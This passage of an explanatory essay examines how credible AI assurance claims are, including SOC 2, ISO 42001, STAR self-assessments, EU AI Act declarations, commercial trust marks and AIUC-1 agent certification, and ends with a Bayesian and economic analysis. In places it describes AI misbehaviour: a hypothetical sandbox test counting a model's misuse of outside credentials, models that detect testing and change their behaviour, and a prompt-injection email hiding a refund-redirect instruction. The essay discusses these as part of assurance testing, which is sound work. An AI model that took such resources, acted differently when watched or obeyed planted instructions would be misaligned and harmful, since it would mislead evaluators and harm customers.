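# Self-issued assurance badges in the AI market and what makes an assurance claim credible

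## What an assurance badge says and who stands behind it

Companies that sell AI products often publish logos, certificates and short statements about how safe, secure or well run those products are. An assurance claim is a seller's statement that a product or company meets specified requirements, offered to buyers as a reason to rely on the product. A badge is the logo, seal, label or short phrase that displays the claim without the evidence. On a web page, a badge based on months of work by outside auditors can look much the same as one based on a questionnaire that the seller filled in about itself.

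OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page shows a typical row of five badges. The first is for a SOC 2 report. Three more carry the word "Certified" beside the number of an ISO standard (27001, 27701 or 42001), and the last is marked as a Level One self-assessment under the STAR programme. For each badge, a buyer can ask who makes the claim, what it covers and what evidence supports it.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company's controls for security and related matters, such as confidentiality and privacy. So an accounting firm stands behind the SOC 2 badge, though OpenAI does not name the firm on the page. The firm examined controls around the business versions of ChatGPT and around the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Customers can get it through OpenAI's *Trust Portal* once they have an account,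 but casual visitors see only the logo.

The three ISO badges refer to management-system standards, which set out how an organisation should run its processes, not how its product should behave. ISO 27001 covers information security, ISO 27701 privacy and ISO 42001 AI. A private auditing company stands behind the claim. OpenAI publishes its ISO 27001 certificate with a list of the services it covers. According to Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, an ISO 42001 certificate confirms that the company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. It does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

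STAR is a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, Level 1 is a self-assessment and Level 2 requires a third-party audit. OpenAI writes that the registry "evaluated" its products, but the badge underneath is labeled "Self-Assessment", which is accurate because the evidence is a set of OpenAI's own answers. The public entry is Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024). OpenAI last renewed the answers on June 24, 2025. About a year later, the Alliance had marked them "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated them within their validity period. The Alliance adds that this does not necessarily indicate non-compliance.

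Even when an outsider did the checking, the badge doesn't show which products, risks, sites and period the assessment covered. A buyer needs a separate page for that, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which has a table of ten products and the frameworks that apply to each. ChatGPT Enterprise has ticks for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, while ChatGPT Business has ticks for only two of the three. The table doesn't include the ordinary consumer plans.

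### Why buyers look at badges

The seller of an AI product knows things about it that a buyer cannot easily find out. For example, a hospital choosing an AI assistant for its staff can learn from a week's trial whether the assistant writes usable notes, but not which of the vendor's employees can read those notes, whether the vendor deletes them on schedule, how often testers got past the safety filters, or what went wrong in the last security incident. The vendor already knows most of this or could look it up. To find out for itself, the hospital would need access to the vendor's systems, specialists to examine them, and a lot of time, and every other customer would have to do the same.

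A shared outside assessment could spare many buyers from each having to assess a product themselves. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, argued that certification could enlarge the market for trustworthy AI by "bridging information and knowledge gaps". It also said that gaining enough legitimacy and credibility would be a major challenge for any certification programme. A buyer such as a hospital that cannot inspect the product usually cannot inspect the assessment either, so it has to judge the assessment by who carried it out and under what rules.

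### First, second and third parties

The standard vocabulary for assurance claims comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". This can involve testing, inspecting or auditing a product, process, person or organisation. The standard sorts these activities by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed.

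In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or a product it provides. The work still counts as first-party if an outside consultant does it on the organisation's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC give the example of internal audits by an external consultant. By the same rule, a security firm that tests a model on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control is doing first-party work, however well known the firm is.

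A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, most obviously a customer that sends its own staff to inspect a supplier. Consumer groups, government purchasing bodies and regulators acting to protect consumers also count as second parties, although some readers may think of regulators as neutral outsiders.

A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so an assessment can still be third-party if the seller pays for it. ISO/IEC 17000 treats impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property.

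### Pledges, declarations, certificates, attestations and accreditation

An assessment becomes useful to buyers when someone issues a statement about the result. ISO/IEC call this attestation, which means issuing a statement, following a decision, that the requirements have been shown to be met. The statement alone gives no contractual or legal guarantee. It is called a declaration, or self-declaration, when the seller makes it about itself, and certification when a third party makes it about a product, process or organisation. Accreditation is a third party's statement about an assessor. It confirms that a certification body, laboratory or inspector is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no special word for a statement by a second party.

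A pledge falls outside this scheme. It is a promise about conduct, often future conduct, and usually contains no requirement precise enough to check.

Accountants use "attestation" in a narrower sense, which causes some confusion. Amato's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* quotes Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, as saying that SOC 2 "is not a certification". It is an examination that a licensed accountant signs, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The ISO/IEC definition of certification, read literally, is broad enough to cover an accountant's favourable opinion, so the two professions are partly disagreeing about terminology. But Pawlicki also has a practical reason for insisting on the distinction. A SOC 2 engagement can cover one or more of five areas: security, availability,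 processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two companies with the same logo may have had different areas examined, and only the report shows which.

| Kind of statement | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The seller | OpenAI writes that it is "committed to protecting" customer data |
| Self-declaration | The seller | OpenAI answers the STAR Level 1 questionnaire about its own controls |
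| Certification | A certification body | An auditing company certifies OpenAI's security management system against ISO 27001 |
| Accountant's attestation | A licensed accountant | An accounting firm gives its opinion on OpenAI's controls in a SOC 2 report |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The UK Accreditation Service approves the British Standards Institution to issue ISO 42001 certificates, as CEPA reported |

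OpenAI lists its SOC 2 report, ISO certificates and STAR questionnaire under the heading "Our accreditations". None of them is an accreditation in the ISO/IEC sense, where the term refers to checking assessors, because OpenAI is not acting as an assessor here. This loose usage is common and may mislead few people about anything concrete, but it applies the term to a list that includes a questionnaire OpenAI filled in itself.

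### The chain behind a credible certificate

A credible certificate depends on several organisations, each doing a different job. Intercom, which sells an AI customer-service agent called Fin, provides a fairly complete example. The standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Intercom's *Building trust through responsible AI* names the company's assessor, the auditing firm Schellman, and the body that accredited Schellman, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Schellman's *ISO business policy* directs the public to a directory where they can look up a client's certification status.

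ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so the phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. ISO also does not allow companies to use its logo in connection with certification. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that the certification body issues the certificate under its own name and logo, with a reference to the standard. The accreditor checks the certification body against published rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

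The register lets a buyer check a claim without relying on the seller's paperwork. OpenCorporates, a company-data firm, warns its own customers in its *Trust portal* that a PDF certificate proves little, because forgers commonly take the number of a genuine expired certificate and change the dates. It sends them to the certifier's database instead. Buyers can also use CertSearch, an international database. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* notes that it holds only accredited certificates and shows the status of both the certificate and the body that issued it.

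SOC 2 has a similar arrangement. The AICPA's auditing board writes the standards, a licensed accountant does the examination, and state licensing and peer review serve roughly the same purpose as accreditation does for certifiers. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes how the institute refers unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy. SOC 2 has no close counterpart to the public register, and a buyer normally has to ask the seller for the report.

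### Where a link can be missing

A logo can look the same when any of these links is missing. Sometimes nobody can certify against the standard, as with ISO 20400, a guidance document on sustainable purchasing. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023) warns buyers that offers of certification against it "have no value", though an independent party may still give an opinion that refers to the document. *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance with the standards*, from the US health department (HHS), explains that the Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, does not require certification and that the department does not endorse or recognise private certificates. Intercom nevertheless lists HIPAA and SOC 2 among the standards against which it is "certified", though its *Security & Trust* more carefully uses "compliance" for those two and "certification" for the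 ISO standards. In AI, the same mistake is likely with voluntary guidance documents such as the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Hadfield, Arai and colleagues, 2024) found that people were already using many such documents for conformity assessment, although most were not written for that purpose.

In other cases an assessor exists but examined something else. The small AI vendor behind aiagens.ch's *Trust Center* lists ISO 27001 as "Active" because its infrastructure sits in certified data centres, so the certificate belongs to the data centre operator. The vendor also lists "HIPAA Ready" as "Active", based on its own design, and puts SOC 2 on the "Roadmap", which makes it a pledge. It discloses all this in the small print. Genuine certificates can cause a subtler version of the same confusion. Hadfield and colleagues note that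 people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, and a buyer who reads "ISO 42001 Certified" beside a chatbot could easily make that mistake.

The accreditor can be missing too. A seller's claim to hold a certificate does not show that anyone checked the auditor, as speakers from the certification body Kantara said in Biometric Update's *Certification becoming trust signal for procurement and market positioning*. Kantara sells checked certification and has an interest in saying this, but the point holds. However, accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable. Accreditors also differ in where their authority comes from. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owner, meaning whoever is responsible for the rules behind the badge, so a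 buyer may have to ask who recognises the accreditor.

A badge can outlast the assessment behind it. A third-party mark of conformity is supposed to rest on a scheme that includes surveillance, or repeated checking, according to IEC's (2021) summary of the standard on such marks. If the seller no longer meets the requirements, the issuer can suspend or withdraw its statement. But the seller controls the image on its own website, so the badge may stay up. The lapse shows in the register, as it did with OpenAI's STAR entry.

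Some logos are also deliberately broad. AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026) offers a general logo to any service company that has received a SOC 1, SOC 2 or SOC 3 report from a licensed accountant. A SOC 1 report concerns controls that matter for customers' financial reporting, so the general logo does not show that an accountant examined the company's security.

### Certification inflation

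Certification inflation is the spread of a badge to sellers who would fail a real check. As it spreads, buyers learn less from seeing the badge, and the badge loses value for everyone who uses it. If thirty of a hundred vendors would pass a careful examination and only those thirty carry the badge, a buyer who insists on it always gets a sound vendor. If thirty others obtain it through a lax assessor or a generous reading of the rules, the same buyer gets a sound vendor half the time. Once all hundred have it, the buyer's chance falls to 30%, the same as choosing a vendor at random.

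A badge can become common without inflating. If thirty vendors held a badge and sixty weaker ones improved their controls and passed the same careful examination, all ninety would deserve it. The badge would help buyers less in choosing among vendors, but they could still rely on what it stands for. Inflation occurs when the number of badges grows faster than the number of vendors who deserve them, and buyers cannot tell from the logos alone which kind of growth has occurred. This also hurts vendors who paid for a thorough examination, because their badge looks exactly like the one their competitors got cheaply.

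## Badges and audit claims on AI products

By late 2026, companies selling AI products could display anything from a one-line promise to a certificate earned only after thousands of hostile test prompts. Pledges rank last by how much outsiders check, while AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, ranks near the top. This ranking is rough because outsiders can review a company's paperwork in depth without ever trying its product.

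### Promises, trust pages and public questionnaires

Vendors usually publish their pledges, which nobody checks, on a trust page with their certificates, policies and badges. The vendor decides what appears there, and a claim gets no extra checking by being on the page. Badge issuers expect their logos to appear on these pages. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, gives certified vendors a badge for trust centers, website footers and sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, holds the certificate itself, and its advice to buyers is to ask for the full report rather than rely on the badge alone.

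A public register provides a little more assurance. In STAR for AI, the AI branch of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme, every vendor at the self-assessment level answers the same questions, so buyers can compare vendors. The questions come from the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's list of safeguards for AI systems. A false answer is somewhat risky because customers, competitors and former employees can read it, but the Alliance does not inspect the product.

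The same registry also carries claims backed by much more evidence. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on June 30 that companies with a STAR listing could add the AIUC-1 mark to it. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. One listing may therefore show a vendor's own answers beside the result of an outside audit. For a self-assessment, the registry is a reliable record only of what the vendor answered, although the Alliance calls it the "publicly available source of truth for trusted AI and Cloud". The announcement does not give the number of AI products listed.

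### System cards and risk reports

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which reports what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports, in which they judge how much danger remains. These documents can be long and technical, and most buyers may see only a single word of them.

Suppose a developer rates the risk of dangerous behavior from its new model as low. Its report might describe a test in which staff put the model in a sandbox (a closed test environment), deliberately left some gaps in it, and counted how often the model used passwords or files from outside. The report might then compare that rate with the rates for the developer's earlier models.

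In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, such a rating is a first-party claim, because the developer builds the model, runs the tests and decides what counts as "low". However, a detailed report gives a reader far more information than a badge does, especially if it includes unfavorable findings. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that more capable models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. Where this happens, good results are weaker evidence about ordinary use, whoever runs the test.

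Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that candor also puts developers at a disadvantage. A company that documents its model's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors its weak points, while a competitor that publishes little avoids that exposure. They add that buyers have limited reason to trust voluntary disclosures that nobody has verified. Both points seem right. A damaging admission in a system card is probably more believable than a favorable rating, but a developer can leave the admission out.

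System cards describe models, but most buyers purchase products built on models. A hospital buying a note-taking assistant that runs on Claude could learn from Anthropic's documents how the model resists misuse, but not how the assistant's vendor stores patient notes, what instructions it gives the model or which hospital systems the assistant can reach.

### Declarations under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes self-assessment a legal duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or score consumers' credit. A provider is roughly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. It must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

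For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance through a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. No outside body takes part, except that providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they have followed the relevant European standards or common specifications. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Under internal control, the marking records the provider's own conclusion, though some buyers may read it as government approval.

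The declaration has more force than an ordinary self-declaration because the law sets the requirements and authorities can enforce them. The provider must keep the declaration and technical documentation available to authorities for ten years. If a system does not comply, authorities can order the provider to fix or withdraw it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who scored ten AI governance instruments from public documents, rated the high-risk regime "Strong" on assurance. That rating fits the legal duties better than the checking, which the provider mostly does itself.

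Buyers may not see many of these declarations for some time. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties would have applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with final deadlines of December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### Contract badges and commercial trust marks

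With commercial marks, a private company writes the criteria, does the checking and issues the badge. The checks can be quite narrow. TermScout's *What is the Certify™ AI Badge* describes a certification for the terms in a vendor's AI contracts. TermScout reviews clauses on trust, data handling and compliance, and says this validates their alignment with "emerging AI standards and best practices". It does not name those standards or say what a contract needs to pass.

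TermScout reads the promises in a vendor's contract but does not check whether the vendor keeps them. A buyer who sees the words "Certify AI" on a product page could easily assume that someone had examined the AI. A good contract is still useful, because a customer may have a legal claim if a vendor promises not to train models on the customer's data and then does so.

The mark from Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification group, covers more ground. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* lists seven criteria:

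- risk management
- data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The criteria for Nemko's mark closely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Nemko's staff first decide which products and risks to cover, then evaluate the vendor's documents and processes against the criteria. The work takes four to eight weeks for a low-risk system and ten to twelve for a high-risk one. The mark lasts two years, with an audit each year.

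Nemko advertises the mark as verification that AI systems meet "the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". Further down, it says the assessment does not currently include direct testing of the model for bias, accuracy or explainability. The assessment also leaves out full penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into a product. So for the seventh criterion, a reviewer may read how a vendor measures accuracy without independently measuring it. Nemko deserves credit for publishing the exclusions, but a buyer who sees only the seal won't know about them. Nemko also says the mark is recognized internationally, but doesn't say by whom, or what happens to the mark if a vendor fails an annual audit.

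New marks are still appearing. AIQA Global, which calls itself "the first independent AI governance ratings firm", launched another product seal on November 5 with *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). As the title suggests, the pitch is about how a company runs its AI.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated only one of the ten instruments they scored, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, as a strong market signal. They complain that buyers can't easily use the results of the other nine to compare products. The scores are their own judgments, and they wrote the paper for the Digital Trust Council to argue for a new kind of certification.

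### ISO/IEC 42001 on a product page

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have stronger institutional backing than the commercial marks because the certifier didn't write the standard and may itself be accredited. BSI, the British certification body, holds accreditation for this work from American, Dutch and British accreditors, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The rules for certifiers are also fairly specific. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

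*ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online study guide, describes the audit's two stages. Auditors first review the company's documents and decide whether it is ready. They then look at how the company applies its processes to real models. People who did not take part in the audit then make the certification decision. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return after about one year and two years to examine part of the system, and they can make an extra visit after a serious AI incident.

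ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI, but vendors put the certificate on product pages, where it works as a claim about the product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues gave the standard a score of "None" for market signaling. That may be fair as a comment on its design, but OpenAI and Intercom already use the certificate as a market signal by displaying it to customers.

Accredited certificates are also fairly new. ANAB, the American accreditor, approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American accounting firm accredited the following May. Neither Sensiba nor BSI says how many certificates it has issued, and there seems to be no public count of AI products whose makers hold one.

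### The schemes side by side

AIUC-1 differs from the schemes above because people outside the vendor test the product itself and an auditor then reviews the evidence. The table compares it with the others.

| Claim | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | Is the product tested? | Who pays | What the public can see | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge or trust page | Vendor | Nobody, apart from the issuers of any badges shown | No | Vendor | The page | Vendor edits the page |
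| STAR for AI self-assessment | Cloud Security Alliance | Vendor | No | Vendor, at least in staff time | The vendor's answers | In STAR, the Alliance marks out-of-date answers "Deprecated" |
| System card or risk report | Developer | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Yes, but usually the model and not the buyer's product | Developer | The document | Developer revises or replaces it |
| EU declaration after internal control | EU legislators | Provider | Yes, by the provider | Provider | CE marking and, for most listed uses, an entry in an EU database | Authorities can order a fix or remove the system from the market |
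| TermScout badge | TermScout | TermScout | No, only contract terms | Not stated | Badge | Not stated |
| Nemko Digital mark | Nemko | Nemko | No | Not stated, presumably the vendor | Mark, with a notation of what Nemko validated | Expires after two years; no stated rule for early withdrawal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | ISO and IEC | Certification body | No | Company seeking the certificate | Certificate and, if accredited, its status in a register | Expires after three years; certifier can suspend or withdraw it |
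| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, with outside contributors | AIUC and an auditor | Yes, the agent | Vendor | Badge, sometimes also on a STAR listing | Expires after 12 months, or earlier if quarterly tests stop |

### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, writing code or issuing refunds. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit and which of its tools and data sources to include. Zeltser advises buyers to check the model versions, tools and data flows in the report, because a vague phrase such as "the agent" may not cover the version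 they would use.

The requirements fall into six areas. Data and privacy includes leaks between customers and the use of customer data for training. Security includes resistance to attacks, while safety covers harmful output and its review by people. For reliability, AIUC looks for invented answers and actions that go beyond what the agent should do. Accountability concerns the organization, including who approves changes and what happens after a failure. Society covers misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

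Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for an AIUC-1 support service, describes the standard as having 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Because half of the controls are optional, two vendors with the same badge may have rather different safeguards, so a buyer needs the audit report to see which ones apply. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which changes these numbers, so a buyer also needs to know which version the auditor used.

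### How the testing works

The assessment usually takes between four and ten weeks. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes four steps after the vendor has chosen the agent:

1. AIUC's team collects policies, technical documents and test procedures and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to close them, which can include updating policies and helping with technical changes.
3. AIUC tests the agent against realistic attack scenarios.
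4. An auditor evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

The third step most clearly separates AIUC-1 from a review of documents. Sensiba says an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can get a certificate. Some use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a tester could email a customer-service agent about a late parcel, hide a line in the message telling it to send the refund to a different account, and record whether it obeys. Other scenarios test whether the agent will invent a refund policy, reveal another customer's data or call a tool it has no permission to use.

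When testers find a weakness, the vendor gets a chance to fix it before the certificate is issued. Customers get a better product, but the certificate alone doesn't show how the agent did at first. Schellman, Fin and Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* all describe the testing, but none gives a pass mark. A buyer who wants to know how often attacks succeeded has to look in the evaluation results, which the vendor receives with the audit report.

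The depth of testing also varies by area. According to Zeltser, some of the safety and society controls involve judgment, and documents alone can satisfy them. Sensiba calls AIUC-1 "the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today" and says it is the only one to combine a review of production code, configuration and logs with adversarial testing of the agent. Sensiba has an interest in making this claim because it earns money from these audits, but the combination does go well beyond what Nemko or an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines.

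### Retesting every quarter

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. Policies and other operational controls are reviewed once a year. The technical testing is more frequent because agents change quickly and attackers find new methods.

It also creates a record that buyers can ask for. The certificate reflects the annual audit, as Zeltser notes, so a buyer looking at it in its tenth month should request the latest quarterly test results. Fin writes that the certificate depends on these tests continuing, but does not explain how AIUC tells existing customers when a certificate lapses or how bad a retest result would have to be for AIUC to withdraw one. A buyer cannot tell from the badge whether a vendor that fails a retest must stop using it or gets time to fix the problem.

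### AIUC's several roles

In the ISO/IEC 42001 system, different organizations write the standard, accredit the certifiers and issue the certificates. AIUC does all three for AIUC-1. It also runs the technical tests and sells insurance for AI agents, which the certification makes possible.

Contributors from Stanford, MIT, MITRE and the law firm Orrick, among others, helped AIUC develop the AIUC-1 standard. The Cloud Security Alliance also contributed, and it now displays the AIUC-1 mark on its own register. Outside auditors do the audits, but only AIUC can issue a certificate. BSI says its part is the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies and processes. Sensiba says it sends its finished audit report to AIUC, which then issues the certificate.

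AIUC also decides who may audit. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorized auditor, and Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind followed. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on November 4, having received provisional accreditation during a witness audit, which is an audit that the accreditor observes. So AIUC appears to check how auditors work, not only their paperwork. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor. The ISO/IEC definition allows this, but it means that a buyer who trusts an AIUC-1 auditor's accreditation is relying on AIUC's own judgment.

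An independent attestation comes from an assessor who had no part in building what it assesses. AIUC's testing does not fully meet that definition if AIUC first helped the vendor rewrite its policies and adjust its technical safeguards. The auditor's report comes closer. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor on these engagements, never as a consultant. The safest reading is that an AIUC-1 certificate combines an outside audit with tests by a company that also helped the vendor close gaps.

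Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business counteracts these conflicts, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC and the much better-known American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched a joint certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The two organizations say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined.

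AIUC-1 covers prompt injection and unsafe actions by an agent, which a SOC 2 report does not specifically address, and it is designed not to repeat what SOC 2 covers. A buyer choosing an AI agent would therefore often want both. Several AIUC-1 auditors, including BDO, Grant Thornton and Sensiba, are accounting firms, so the same firm could plausibly do both assessments.

The partnership also makes the terminology harder to follow because it puts an examination (SOC 2) and a certification (AIUC-1) under one name. The accountant's opinion and the AIUC certificate come from different organizations and are made under different rules. Before relying on the combination, a buyer should find out whether the accountant's opinion extends to AIUC's attack tests or only to the company's controls, and whether both cover the same product and period. The AICPA's name gives AIUC-1 more standing among people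 who already rely on SOC 2 reports, but the partnership does not by itself give AIUC an outside accreditor.

### How many products carry the AIUC-1 badge

No one seems to have published a count of AIUC-1 certificates. KPMG, which had one of its own AI systems certified, names the legal AI company Harvey, the coding tool Cursor, the app builder Lovable and Fin among the other holders. Supporters also cite the AIUC-1 consortium's more than 250 members. KPMG describes them as security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies, while Sensiba describes them as leaders from the Fortune 500. Either way, the figure counts people who support or help shape the standard, so it is weak evidence of how many agents have passed.

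For now, many holders advertise being early. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn the certificate, and KPMG called itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. In November, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported BlackLine's claim to be the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it. All three claims can be true because each company chose a category in which it was first.

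## When a badge gives a buyer information

A badge helps a buyer choose only if good products carry it more often than bad ones. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance that a good product has the badge, divided by the chance that a bad product has it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds after seeing the badge = odds before × P(badge given good) ÷ P(badge given bad)

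The odds are the chance that a product is adequate divided by the chance that it is not. If 60% of the products in a market are adequate, the odds before the buyer sees a badge are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

### A lax scheme and a strict one

Suppose there are 100 products, 60 adequate and 40 inadequate, and every seller applies for a badge. A lax scheme passes 95% of the adequate products and 80% of the inadequate ones. A strict scheme passes 80% of the adequate products and 10% of the inadequate ones.

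| | Lax scheme | Strict scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Good products with the badge | 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Bad products with the badge | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 8 |
| Chance that a product with the badge is good | 64% | 92% |
| Chance that a product without it is good | 27% | 25% |

The lax badge raises the buyer's confidence only from 60% to 64%, so it is hardly worth checking for. The strict badge raises it to 92%, but a buyer who insists on it will also reject 12 good products.

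A product without a badge is almost equally likely to be bad under both schemes. Only 11 products fail the lax check, and 8 of those are bad, so the lax scheme is useful mainly for identifying the few products that don't earn its badge. But this assumes that every seller applied. If only half apply, regardless of quality, a badge means the same as before, while a product without one has a 57% chance of being good under the lax scheme and 49% under the strict one. Many good vendors have probably not applied yet for a certificate as new as AIUC-1, so a buyer should read little into its absence.

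Which sellers apply matters even more. If all the bad sellers apply to the lax scheme but only half of the good ones do, a product with the badge has a 47% chance of being good, and the buyer would do better to pick at random.

Failing more bad products makes a badge more informative than passing more good ones does. If the strict scheme passed every good product, its likelihood ratio would rise from 8 to 10. If it instead passed only 5% of bad products, down from 10%, the ratio would double to 16. The chance that a badged product is bad also depends on how many products in the market are adequate. If only 20% are, a product with even the strict badge has a one-in-three chance of being bad.

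Several badges together can give a buyer more information than one, because the buyer multiplies their likelihood ratios. Five lax badges would raise the buyer's estimate from 60% to 78%, still well below the estimate after one strict badge. Even that increase assumes the five checks are independent, meaning that a bad product that passes one is no more likely than other bad products to pass the next. Assessors who all read the same policy documents will tend to miss the same problems.

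Milgrom (1981) put this idea in general form in *Good News and Bad News*. One piece of evidence is better news than another, whatever the buyer believed beforehand, exactly when it favors the higher quality level over the lower one more strongly than the other does, for every pair of quality levels. Evidence that is equally likely at every level is neutral and does not change the buyer's beliefs. If any vendor can put a logo on its website and every vendor does, the logo is neutral.

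A buyer almost never knows the two pass rates. For AIUC-1, the auditors describe the testing but don't even give a pass mark. So the buyer has to work out from the sellers' incentives whether bad vendors are likely to have the badge. Economists have studied those incentives since 1970.

### Markets with hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. In a dollar version of his used-car example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only the owners of cars worth $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the cars still on offer are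 worth only about $560 on average to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every trade would have benefited both sides.

Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the honest business it drives away. The remedies he describes are guarantees, brand names (which let customers punish a bad product by buying less later), and licensing or certification.

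The car example fits AI products only loosely. The owner of a good car can keep driving it if the price is too low, but an AI vendor gains nothing by keeping its software to itself and can usually serve another customer cheaply. Good vendors therefore have less reason to leave the market. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, make the same point about their own model, where the seller's costs and alternatives do not depend on quality and Akerlof's problem does not arise.

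The more likely damage in AI is that vendors stop paying for quality. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge products by the market average, the reward for a good product goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the one who made it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply this to AI and argue that a company that pays for safety teams and hostile testing cannot charge extra for them. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors, who can ask for documents that most customers never see.

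Akerlof also assumes that sellers know what they are selling. A vendor knows whether it deletes customer data on schedule, but it may not know how its agent would respond to an attack that nobody has tried on it.

### Signals that cost bad sellers more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that a costly signal, such as a degree, can separate strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the weak ones more, in money and effort combined. In his example, weak workers are worth 1 to an employer and strong workers 2, and a given amount of education costs strong workers half as much as weak ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

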